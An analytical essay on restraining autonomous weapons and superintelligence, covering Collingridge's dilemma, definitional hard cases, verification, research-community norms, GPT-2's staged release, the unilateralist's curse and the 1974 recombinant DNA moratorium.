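Opponents and supporters of a halt both rely on the premise that countries feel forced to follow one another, but they disagree about whether an agreement could change that. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, which warned that a halt by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It cited Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a plan to build superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment.

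### Collingridge's dilemma and the cost of waiting

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a problem that affects any attempt to restrain a technology early. Equitable Growth's *In-use and emerging technologies* quotes his summary, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, attributes this later difficulty to people and institutions that have adjusted to the technology and now have an interest in keeping it.

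The dilemma both supports and undermines the case for early restraint. Restraint is easier early on, but that is also when people know least about what to restrain.

According to Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Collingridge wanted societies to keep several options open and to prefer technologies whose mistakes are quick to discover and cheap to correct, rather than to ban things early. He looked for signs that a technology would be hard to correct, including long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure. Small drones have few of these features, while the data centres that train frontier AI have most of them.

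Collingridge also thought people should avoid decisions they cannot take in small steps. If losing control of a superintelligence is permanent, building one is such a decision, and his approach favours holding back. It gives less support to an early ban on autonomous weapons, which an army could scrap if they turned out badly. But he also saw competition as an obstacle to correction, because competitors concentrate on improving the same technology and stop looking for alternatives.

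One of his examples looks a lot like an arms race. Energy planners assumed high demand, just in case, and built power stations to meet it. Consumers then used more because the supply was larger, which seemed to prove the planners right. Armies that build a weapon in case their rivals do can get the same false confirmation when the rivals respond.

Fujimoto and Benz apply the early half of the dilemma to military AI. Countries are still working out what they want from it, so the time for arms control "may not be now". They suggest starting with confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation without setting limits. Waiting is risky because defence contractors have already formed partnerships with leading AI companies, and drone makers already sell last-mile autonomy. Fujimoto and Benz acknowledge that negotiations are slow and that AI may have advanced before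 the talks finish.

Developers of superintelligence might likewise prefer to carry on and pause when the danger is clearer. Scher and colleagues give three reasons against this:

- **Warning**: no reliable method predicts when an AI system will develop dangerous capabilities.
- **Control**: before a dangerous model exists, governments only have to restrict those who could train one. Afterwards they also have to control everyone who can run it.
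- **Efficiency**: the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls about threefold each year.

The last of these compounds quickly. If the trend continued, a model that needs 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train today would need only 10²² in a little over four years, and inspectors would have to watch data centres a hundredth of the size. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, equalled about two years of ordinary progress.

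These are good reasons to expect a later pause to be harder, but a government that acts now still has to decide what to prohibit without having seen the danger.

### Defining the capability in advance

The standard definition of an autonomous weapon covers any system that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, object that this includes missile interceptors, missiles that home in on radars, and landmines, which armies have used for decades. Read literally, the definition could also include a combat dog.

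Stricter definitions can appear to remove the problem without changing any weapons. In 2017 the British defence ministry reserved the word "autonomous" for systems capable of understanding "higher-level intent and direction", and then stated that it had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing any. Taddeo and Blanchard's definition requires a weapon to be able to change its own internal states. Lundgren and Wood argue that this settles the ethical debate in advance, because no such weapon could lawfully be used. Their claim seems overstated, since any computer changes its internal state as it runs, but they are right that a definition can prejudge the debate.

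*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) adds that autonomy is a matter of degree and that no accepted test shows when a weapon is fully autonomous. Many campaigners therefore prefer to require meaningful human control, a disputed standard under which a person must understand and be able to decide on each use of force. The American directive instead calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which gives commanders more discretion. Liu (2025), in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, lists how to define these weapons and how to ensure human control among the main disagreements between states.

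Lundgren and Wood propose a simple base definition to which lawyers and officials can add terms for each purpose, such as the kind of target. This is a fair reply, because a ban does not need to cover every autonomous weapon. A ban limited to weapons that select people as targets would not affect most missile defence. The premise is therefore true enough for weapons, although states have not agreed on the wording.

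Superintelligence is harder to define in a usable way. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) casts doubt on whether the law can easily specify, in computational terms, when a system resembles a human mind. Even with a perfect test, inspectors could check only systems that somebody had already built.

Supporters of a ban respond by proposing to restrict the steps that lead to superintelligence. The draft treaty discussed in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* forbids activities that "materially advance toward" it, on the grounds that nobody knows when further progress would produce it. Scher and colleagues would set numerical limits, prohibiting any training run above 10²⁴ operations and requiring approval and monitoring for those above 10²².

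A limit like this is precise about computing power, but Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much training is dangerous, so they set the limit low. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two openly available models from 2025, were trained with about four and five times as much computing power as it would allow, respectively. The rule would therefore stop developers from training new models of a kind the public already uses, and it could still allow a dangerous model trained more efficiently.

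### Four hard cases

A definition that sounds clear may give odd results for real systems. Lundgren and Wood quote a working description of lethal autonomous weapons that a United Nations expert group on the subject produced in 2026. It covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention in a way that causes loss of life.

According to an unofficial United Nations transcript of the group's final session, its chair explained that under the wording, a system is judged by what it can do, whatever its designers intended it for. The chair also said that soldiers choose the target when they identify a particular enemy formation and send a weapon against it, but the weapon chooses when they give it a category, such as any tank in a valley, and it decides which ones to attack.

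The table compares the expert group's wording with a narrower ban on weapons that select and attack people.

| Weapon | Ban on weapons that select people | Expert group's wording |
|---|---|---|
| A ship's automatic missile defence | Does not apply | Applies if the system can also select and shoot down a crewed aircraft |
| A loitering munition that picks its own target | Applies if it hunts people, but not if it hunts radars | Applies in both cases if the attack can kill |
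| A drone that attacks after losing its radio link | Applies if it selects a new person, but not if it continues towards the one its pilot chose | Applies if it is able to select a new target, even if it rarely does |

The ship's missile defence is the easiest of these to allow, because it fires at incoming missiles and has to react faster than a person can. The American directive exempts supervised systems that protect crewed ships in this way from the senior review that other autonomous weapons need, as long as they select only objects as targets. The expert group's wording could still cover them, because it applies regardless of a system's main purpose.

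A loitering munition is an expendable aircraft that circles over an area until it finds a target to crash into. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) dates the type to the 1980s and early 1990s, when armies wanted it for attacking air defences. Israel's Harpy, for example, seeks out radars. A ban on weapons that select people as targets would not cover the Harpy, even though a radar's crew may well die when it hits, but would cover the same aircraft if it had a camera and software that looks for soldiers. The distinction may seem arbitrary to the crew, but inspectors and engineers could apply it.

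The drone that loses its link is the hardest case, because who chooses the target can change during a single flight. If the pilot locked on to a vehicle before the signal dropped, a person chose the target and the machine only finishes the attack. If the vehicle has gone and the drone looks for another, the machine chooses. Enforcing a rule about conduct would require records from the drone to show which happened, but the attack usually destroys the drone. A rule about capability is easier to check, but it would cover every drone with the necessary software, including the many that pilots steer all the way to the target.

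The remaining case is a model that does AI research well but is weaker than humans at most other things. It may be the most important system to restrain, even though it is not a superintelligence, because it could start recursive self-improvement. Scher and colleagues want development to stop before AI can automate AI research, since this feedback loop might lead to superintelligence within months or a few years.

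No sharp line separates such a model from an ordinary coding assistant, so any limit on superintelligence has to distinguish among products that companies sell and use every day. Scher and colleagues note that some large companies already say AI writes a substantial share of their code. A rule could limit how much a model speeds up research, but developers would have to measure this themselves and would have a reason to report a low figure.

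### Who would comply

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) lists four conditions that make arms control more likely to succeed. These conditions give different results for lethal autonomous weapons than for superintelligence.

| Condition | Lethal autonomous weapons | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| A clear line between what is allowed and what is not | Possible but disputed | Clear for computing power, unclear for research |
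| A weapon whose horror outweighs its military value | Doubtful while autonomy helps win battles | Yes, for those who expect a catastrophe |
| A way to check on others | Poor | Fairly good while training needs many chips |
| Few states needed | No | Yes, at first |

More than 70 states have said they are ready to negotiate on the expert group's text, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026). But Russia and the United States oppose new binding rules, and talks in November 2026 ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*.

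Even states willing to restrain themselves would find it hard to check on each other. Fujimoto and Benz compare the problem with a nuclear treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told the two apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. Software that selects targets gives off no comparable signal, and an army could install it after the inspectors had left.

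Supporters can reply that a norm may restrain some states even if the most powerful ones ignore it, and that partial compliance would still save lives. This is true, but the premise makes a stronger claim, that enough states will comply that they don't feel forced to follow those that ignore the norm.

Superintelligence involves fewer parties. Scher and colleagues would start with the United States and China, which host most frontier development, and expect them to bring in nearly everyone else through incentives and sanctions. Frontier training is relatively easy to monitor because it takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, as *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) also concluded. The proposed agreement would ban keeping more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, or the equivalent in other chips, together outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost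 about $500,000 in 2025.

The main objection is that work might move underground or abroad. Scher and colleagues think a pause by the United States alone would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that an agreement between the United States and China that nobody enforced elsewhere might last a couple of years. Compliance is technically plausible for superintelligence, but it would require both governments, and Scher and colleagues concede that as of mid-2025 neither was worried enough to agree to a halt.

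### The benefits forgone

Autonomy gives an army drones that still work under jamming and defences that react in time. A country under invasion may value these more than any norm. The narrower ban would restrict armies less than it seems to, because they could still use autonomy against missiles, uncrewed aircraft and other objects. They could no longer send machines to find and kill people unsupervised. How much that matters depends on the war, and a government short of soldiers would probably not consider it a small loss.

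Superintelligence could bring breakthroughs in science and medicine and great economic growth. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would forgo some of these benefits, give up the American lead, impose costs on industry and create some opportunities for authoritarian surveillance. They would keep existing AI and exempt specialised systems such as self-driving cars. A moratorium postpones the benefits of superintelligence rather than cancelling them, if it is eventually lifted. But Scher and colleagues think the halt could last decades, and in that time people would die of diseases that superintelligence might have cured.

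This premise depends almost entirely on how likely the catastrophe is. Someone who puts the risk at 10% will find the benefits small by comparison, while someone who considers it negligible will think restraint means giving up large benefits for nothing.

### Where the two capabilities differ

Lethal autonomous weapons are designed to harm people. Making them more reliable may reduce mistakes, but it does not address the objection that a machine should not decide whom to kill. That objection supports a permanent ban. Superintelligence would do harm mainly if people lost control of it, and better engineering could in principle make it acceptable, so the concern about control supports a moratorium that ends once control is assured.

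Autonomous weapons and superintelligence also differ in whom they harm. The owner of an autonomous weapon gains while its targets suffer, so the owner has little self-interested reason to stop. An uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten its developer along with everyone else, so pausing can be in the developer's own interest in the model of Roussel and colleagues.

Once one firm has written autonomous targeting software, others can copy it at little cost and put it on inexpensive drones. Training frontier AI can be monitored because it takes vast computing power, but this advantage ends once the model is trained, because the finished model is a set of files that can also be copied and takes far less computing power to run than to train.

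Autonomous weapons and frontier AI also have different buyers. Governments buy the weapons, so they restrict themselves when they sign a treaty. Companies build frontier AI for commercial customers, and governments can regulate those companies without giving up any weapons of their own. Fujimoto and Benz, drawing on an article by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, warn that private companies may undervalue national interests as they compete to be first. The difference in buyers is shrinking, however, because defence contractors now want frontier models for military use.

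The case for restraint on weapons thus fails mainly because of problems with compliance. The case for restraint on superintelligence has more of a problem with definition, and it depends on a probability of catastrophe that nobody can measure. A single rule is unlikely to suit both weapons and superintelligence, even if the same six premises support restraint on each.

### Whether "early" has already passed

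The chance to restrain autonomous weapons before they exist passed decades ago for weapons that select objects, and is passing now for weapons that select people. *The AI Risk Spectrum* cites a report to the UN Security Council that autonomous drones tracked and attacked retreating forces in Libya, and quotes a Ukrainian commander whose troops "already conduct fully robotic operations without human intervention". *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) describes autonomous weapons as spreading through wars in Ukraine, the Middle East and Africa, but it counts drones in general, many of which a person still steers. None of these sources shows how often a machine has selected a human target by itself.

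Some kinds of weapon are still at an early stage. Wood and colleagues describe aircraft under development, such as Boeing's Ghost Bat and Turkey's Kizilelma, that would plan and carry out whole missions. They also think AI-controlled swarms of small drones may not be far off. Early restraint could still apply to both, especially to swarms that hunt people.

It is still early in the literal sense, because nobody has built superintelligence. But restraint would have to begin with the systems that lead to it, which companies already sell and depend on, so the easiest time to act has passed. Scher and colleagues thought their proposed agreement would probably be enough if governments adopted it soon. They also saw early signs that developers were making models more capable by having them compute for longer after training, which a limit on training would not restrict.

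## How a research community enforces a norm

No treaty limits either capability, so restraint now depends largely on what the people who build AI expect of each other. Their disapproval acts like the penalty for hurrying in the two-team example. A lost grant, a few resignations and fewer job applicants might be enough to make a small laboratory careful, but they are less likely to sway a company with billions to spend.

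Sundaram (2023) argues in *Existential Risk and Science Governance* that education, professional societies, funding decisions and collective action steer a technology by shaping what researchers consider normal, so regulation from above is not the only alternative to leaving science alone.

### Where the pressure comes from

Enforcement starts with a shared belief that an act is wrong. Members also have to know that their colleagues share the belief, since people who expect to be the only ones objecting tend to keep quiet. Funders, publishers and researchers can then penalise violations by withholding money, publication or their own labour.

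| Mechanism | What a defector loses | Who can ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared belief that the act is wrong | Colleagues' respect | People who disagree, or whose work is secret |
| Conditions set by funders, journals and conferences | Grants, publications and the promotions that depend on them | Companies that pay for their own research, and military programmes |
| Refusal to join or collaborate | Skilled staff, co-authors and time | Anyone who can find replacements |
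| Resignation and public protest | Expertise, contracts and goodwill | Secret programmes, and states that can punish those who refuse |
| Reputation in hiring | Good applicants, or the extra pay needed to attract them | Rich firms |

Funders and publishers have the most formal power. After the recombinant DNA debate, funders of American biology made safety rules a condition of grants. After two studies published in the early 2000s raised fears that they could help people make biological weapons, a group of journals agreed to screen papers for potential misuse, as Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recount in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). AI has had milder rules. From 2020, NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, required authors to discuss the ethical aspects and social consequences of their work, as Sundaram notes. Authors could meet this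 requirement with one paragraph and continue their research.

Funders can also draw researchers towards weapons work. *The implicated scientist* (Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia, 2026) cites an estimate that the potential value of the US Department of Defense's AI spending rose from $269 million in 2022 to $4.3 billion in 2023, which was 95% of all federal AI funding. Some of the department's calls for research proposals favour projects that train students "for the defense workforce". Major AI conferences have also accepted papers co-authored by researchers at Helsing, a German company that makes AI-enabled attack drones.

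Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia urge AI researchers to refuse military money where they can and to look for civilian grants, foundations or crowdfunding instead. They accept that this is easier for some people than for others. A tenured professor has influence over partnerships and funding that a junior researcher lacks, and an international student may face extra risks by joining a protest.

Refusal is also less effective if employers no longer need the people who refuse. According to *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of frontier developers, the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If they are right, researchers may lose much of their bargaining power just as the most dangerous work begins.

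Public protest can get the attention of managers who would ignore a private objection, as when Google's staff pressed the company not to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone images. But a government can retaliate. The American advocacy group ARI (2026) reports that the Pentagon barred Anthropic's model after the company refused to allow its use in fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance.

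Reputation may even protect the defector when the person who raises a concern is the one whose reputation suffers. According to a study reported in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026), 82% of AI workers stay quiet about safety because they fear damage to their reputations.

### What researchers say they will refuse

An early survey, conducted in September and October 2019, covered 524 researchers whose papers had been accepted at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. About 17% of those invited took part. Respondents overwhelmingly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons but objected much less to work on military logistics. A majority also wanted institutions to review research for possible harms before publication. The survey predates ChatGPT's release and the full-scale war in Ukraine, so it is better evidence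 of the norm's early state than of its current one.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, asked 160 AI professionals about working on Pentagon projects. Nearly 40% were neutral, 38% positive and less than a quarter negative. The biggest attraction was the chance to do cutting-edge research on complex problems. The two surveys are compatible if researchers object to particular weapons rather than to all military work. A norm against lethal autonomous weapons would then have much wider support than a boycott of military work.

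In a newer study, *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis*, Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues (2026) surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States about their job searches. They recruited through university departments and online forums, and they warn that the sample is too small to be representative. On average, respondents put pay first and ethical concerns last among six listed considerations.

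Among the 90 who were in their final year or had recently graduated, 48% were unconcerned about military use of their work and 30% were concerned or strongly concerned. They estimated that only 17% of the field shared that concern. Such an error matters in an assurance game. If caution is worthwhile only for a team that is at least 25% sure its rival will be cautious too, as in one version of the two-team example, an estimate of 30% would justify caution but an estimate of 17% would not. Publishing survey results might therefore strengthen a norm without changing anyone's values.

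Abdalla and colleagues also compared students' concerns with where they had applied. Only 55% of applicants said they were less likely to apply to a company after seeing examples of its involvement in a harm that concerned them. Some argued that the company would hire someone else. About a fifth of those who would not change their decision put prestige and salary first, and one respondent's application depended on "how much they are willing to buy my morals from me". Several of those worried about military use said their decision depended on the project, and one would have felt differently about a company that directly developed arms.

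*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. But a researcher can want everyone to slow down and still work for a frontier developer, since resigning alone would not slow the others. The survey therefore shows support for a common limit, but it is weaker evidence that anyone would refuse to work without one.

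### GPT-2 and the norm on publishing

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. It released a much smaller version but held back the full model, the training code and the dataset. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that the model could be misused for fake news, impersonation, online abuse and spam. The company knew that others could reproduce the work, but it hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give researchers time to discuss what they should publish.

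OpenAI then released the model in stages, with 355 million parameters in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Four research organisations got earlier access to study misuse, bias and detection. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the agreement that such partners signed. They had to submit papers for a safety review 30 days before sending them to a publisher, and OpenAI could refuse approval only on safety grounds. The contract backed a community norm, but it bound only those who wanted access.

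Other developers copied some of this caution. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released their own text generator, Grover, in stages, and the company Hugging Face kept some of its language models private. *How to Share Dangerous AI* reports that OpenAI knew of five groups that had replicated the complete model, and that some of those groups also chose staged release.

Students who reproduced GPT-2 made different choices about publishing their versions. Connor Leahy, at the Technical University of Munich, planned to release his, but researchers persuaded him not to. Two students at Brown University published a similar model in August, partly to show that it could be done, and OpenAI had no obvious way to penalise them. Their release came about six months after OpenAI announced GPT-2 and three months before it published the full model.

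By November others had released even larger models, but OpenAI kept to its plan so that the community would have a complete test case of staged release. MIT Technology Review reported a mixed response. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, which brings companies and researchers together, called the staged release "a useful experiment", while other researchers thought the replications had made withholding the model pointless.

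Solaiman and colleagues found minimal evidence that GPT-2 had been misused, but this doesn't show that delaying its release prevented any misuse. They watched public forums, where the people discussing misuse had little technical skill, and acknowledged that they could not easily observe states or sophisticated criminals. Several governments had already experimented with GPT-2 and similar models. The delay's clearest achievement was setting a precedent that let developers hold back a model for safety reasons without appearing to violate scientific norms.

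Staged release also requires a developer to keep control of the model between stages. In 2022 Stability AI offered access to its image generator Stable Diffusion before releasing the model's weights, the files needed to run it. Somebody leaked the weights 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

Since then, the leading companies have become more secretive about much besides dangerous models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored developers on 100 kinds of disclosure, including their training data, computing power, safety tests and the effects of their products.

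| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 100 | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |

The index measures change imperfectly, because in 2024 companies began to submit their own reports, which raised scores, and in 2025 the researchers revised the questions and added new companies. Even so, some companies stopped disclosing things they had disclosed before. Between 2024 and 2025 OpenAI's score fell by 14 points and Meta's by 29. Among the six companies scored in all three years, these two fell from the top two places to the bottom two. IBM's score of 95 shows that a developer can still choose to be open. The top AI start-ups were "barely publishing their research", according to an article in *Science* quoted by Roughly Daily.

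This secrecy weakens most of the mechanisms that enforce a norm. Journals cannot reject papers that nobody submits, and colleagues cannot disapprove of work they don't know about. The GPT-2 precedent may make this worse, because a company can cite safety as its reason for withholding research when secrecy also suits its business. But Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues in the same article that AI research risks speeding up the development of dangerous models whether companies share it or keep it secret.

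### The unilateralist's curse

The replications of GPT-2 illustrate what Bostrom and colleagues call the unilateralist's curse, a problem that arises even when everyone has good intentions. If any one of several people can take an action that affects everybody, and each relies on their own judgment, the decision falls to whoever is most optimistic about the results.

Their model has N agents who all want what is best for everyone. Each estimates the value of an action, and the estimate equals the true value plus a random error. If the action is harmful and each agent has a chance p of mistaking it for beneficial, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

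P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If the true value is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a single agent wrongly acts 15.9% of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one acts is about 50%. The other rows show the effect of a norm that makes each agent less likely to act.

| Chance that each agent goes ahead | 4 agents | 10 agents | 20 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
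| 15.9% | 50% | 82% | 97% |
| 8% | 28% | 57% | 81% |
| 1% | 4% | 10% | 18% |

Halving each agent's chance of going ahead still leaves a 57% chance that at least one of ten will do so. A norm against publishing a dangerous model therefore works only if almost everyone complies, because one release makes the model available to all. A norm against building an uncontrollable superintelligence also requires almost everyone to comply. Partial compliance is worth more with autonomous weapons, because each army that holds back may spare some victims.

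In the model, the agents' errors are independent. Researchers who read the same papers and talk to each other will often make the same mistakes, which lowers the chance that a lone optimist acts but raises the chance that all of them are wrong. The model also leaves out self-interest. A company that profits from going ahead has a reason to judge the risk to be low, so real competitors may do worse than the model's well-meaning agents.

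Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which says that people in this position should be less willing to act alone. They could pool their information, defer to a vote or an existing institution, or allow for the curse in their own reasoning. In one version of the model, a lone agent should act whenever its estimate of the action's value is above zero, but each of two agents should require an estimate of at least 0.54, and each of four should require 1. Bostrom and colleagues cite the biologists' moratorium of 1974 as one example of deferring to a group decision.

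One objection is that dissenters are sometimes right. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have disapproved. They reply that people may remember successful dissent more easily than failed dissent, and that a wider vote, including outsiders, might have supported him. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, defends dissenters more firmly, while *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* argues that people are wrong to think the curse afflicts any group of agents, however rational.

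The objection to acting alone also applies to an employee who exposes a dangerous project. If AI workers simply deferred to the majority in their own company, the people who enforce the norm against racing would stay silent. The group that workers defer to has to include people outside the company who would bear the risk.

A rule that requires unanimity creates the reverse problem, since the most reluctant member decides. Bostrom and colleagues count this as the same curse and give vetoes in the UN Security Council as an example. The Asilomar organisers came close to requiring unanimity when they demanded 90% support. Because a single member can decide for the whole group in both cases, a community can be too slow to adopt a norm as well as too quick to break one.

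### The race to the top

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes that competition can spread caution as well as erode it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes a "Race to the Top" in which a company adopts a responsible practice and gains from it, which pushes its rivals to do the same. He stresses that this does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

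His main example is recruitment. When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Other companies can also adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and its risk analyses can help the public oversee the industry.

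This account of reputation in hiring is plausible, since experienced researchers with several offers have far more bargaining power than the students who told Abdalla and colleagues that they needed any job they could get. But it comes from a chief executive whose company benefits from it, and he gives no figures for how often rivals changed their conduct, which is harder than showing interest in a practice.

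Amodei admits that the strategy has a tension, because a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards but "being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall, despite mistakes, and points to occasions when it gave up revenue or part of its lead. Nobody can check his larger claim, that the industry is safer than it would have been without Anthropic, because there is no industry without Anthropic to compare it with.

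Outsiders can measure whether companies copy each other's transparency, and concern for reputation does not seem to have started a race to the top. In 2025 Anthropic disclosed nearly everything that OpenAI did and more, yet OpenAI's transparency score had fallen. Anthropic's score had also dropped, by five points, and it was among the companies that did not submit a report, so the researchers had to gather its information themselves. The five large developers in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid ranking very low but have little incentive to be highly transparent.

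Critics of self-regulation, such as the Future of Life Institute, want legal requirements instead. Amodei still defends the race to the top, but he now also calls for legislation, including limits on the pace of development.

Rivals are least likely to copy a leader's decision to slow down. A company that copies a safety test may attract recruits and customers at modest cost, but one that copies a delay loses sales and perhaps its place in the race. If pace matters as much as it does in Gan's model, a leader could persuade the whole industry to adopt its safety practices and still put everyone in more danger by making rivals hurry.

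## The recombinant DNA moratorium of 1974 and the meeting of 1975

Scientists have persuaded their rivals to pause research at least once. In July 1974, eleven biologists in the United States asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which researchers make by joining DNA from different organisms. This moratorium, an agreed stop to a defined kind of work until a stated condition is met, lasted seven months. It ended with a 1975 meeting at Asilomar, where AI researchers drew up their own principles in 2017.

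### From one experiment to a public letter

In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and his laboratory were preparing to join bacterial genes to the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. One of his students, Janet Mertz, hoped to copy the combined DNA inside *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. She described the plan at a course that June. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist who taught there, telephoned Berg to object that such bacteria might carry a tumour virus's genes into people. Berg consulted other scientists and postponed the *E. coli* step that autumn.

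*Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) gives a detailed account of these events. Donald Fredrickson directed the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) from 1975 to 1981 and established its rules on this research, so he knew the controversy well but was not a neutral observer.

Berg could restrain only his own laboratory. By 1973 Stanley Cohen at Stanford and Herbert Boyer at the University of California, San Francisco, had a much easier method, which used a single enzyme to cut DNA from different sources so that the cut ends stuck together. Scientists began telephoning Berg for materials. *An Absolute Good?* (2025), in the Science History Institute's magazine *Distillations*, reports that he asked callers about the hazards and found that they had not thought about them. Time's *Doomsday* reports that some planned the same tumour-virus experiment he had given up. Bostrom and colleagues'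 unilateralist's curse applies here, since one careful laboratory achieves little if a less careful one can create the same organism.

Boyer described some of this work in June 1973 at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a research meeting in New Hampshire. Two participants asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, to make time to discuss the hazards. According to Singer's account, quoted in *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), the group voted overwhelmingly on the last morning to write to the National Academy of Sciences and, by a smaller majority, to publish the letter. In the letter, Singer and Söll (1973) warned that researchers might create new viruses "with biological activity of unpredictable nature" and asked for a committee to study the problem. The Academy put Berg in charge of the committee.

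Berg and six others met in April 1974 and decided to call for a moratorium. Drawing on a history by John Lear, Fredrickson reports that Cohen feared the committee would restrict his research unfairly because none of its members were experts in it. Cohen threatened to write his own letter, and Berg invited him to sign the committee's instead. Boyer also signed, as did two more scientists from Stanford. The signers therefore included people who were furthest ahead with the new method and had the most to lose from a pause.

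### What scientists agreed to stop

In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) singled out three groups of experiments. All three can involve plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to each other.

| Experiments | Request |
|---|---|
| Type 1: building plasmids that could give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics or an ability to make toxins that they lacked, or that combine resistances in ways not found in nature | Defer |
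| Type 2: joining DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA | Defer |
| Joining animal DNA to plasmids or to the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria | Weigh carefully |

The pause was to last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or found adequate ways to keep such molecules from spreading. Other recombinant DNA research could continue. The letter's signatories also asked NIH to consider setting up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early in 1975, which gave the pause a likely end date. They acknowledged that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen.

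Compliance seems to have been complete. Grace and the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* both state that scientists universally observed the moratorium, although many objected to it. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, pledged in a 16-page memorandum to stop type 1 experiments he was already doing, and sent hundreds of copies to colleagues. In France, a government research agency imposed similar limits when it reviewed grants.

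The claim of universal compliance is somewhat uncertain, because nobody inspected laboratories and Grace relies partly on Berg's own recollection. In the same period, NIH approved a related policy of sharing potentially hazardous viruses only with outside researchers who signed a memorandum of understanding, but Fredrickson notes that a number of them did not keep to it. Violations of the moratorium in universities are still unlikely, because academic biologists earn credit for an experiment by publishing it and would have gained little from breaking the moratorium secretly. This reasoning does not apply to military laboratories, which have no need to publish.

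### Four days in February

The meeting ran from 24 to 27 February 1975. About 90 Americans and 60 people from 12 other countries attended, nearly all of them scientists, along with 16 journalists.

Three working groups had prepared proposals of differing strictness. The group on plasmids wanted detailed controls on many classes of experiment. The group on animal viruses thought existing precautions for moderately risky tumour viruses were enough for most work. One of its members, Andrew Lewis, dissented because he wanted to wait for safer ways of carrying DNA into cells. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, had signed the 1974 letter. He now wanted to end the moratorium without the plasmid group's restrictions, and Singer asked him what had changed in six months.

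To resolve this dispute, Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist at Cambridge, championed the use of bacteria and viruses too weak to live outside the laboratory, so that an escape would matter much less. The idea was not completely new, but it caught on. Several participants worked late that night and by morning had designed, on paper, a potentially safer virus for carrying DNA into bacteria.

On the last evening, the law professor Roger Dworkin explained how courts might hold scientists liable for any harm. Another law professor, Alexander Capron, told the audience that it was "not competent to judge the risk-benefit ratio of experiments", because that was a decision for society. Berg thought the lawyers' talks changed the outcome, because afterwards many scientists felt they could not leave without making a recommendation.

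The organisers wrote a statement overnight. According to a recollection that Grace quotes, they had decided against holding a vote because they expected to lose it. Brenner asked for one anyway, and the participants approved the principles overwhelmingly. About four people raised their hands against the final statement, including Watson, Cohen and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg. The scientists Waclaw Szybalski and Philippe Kourilsky later told Fredrickson that they had also voted no.

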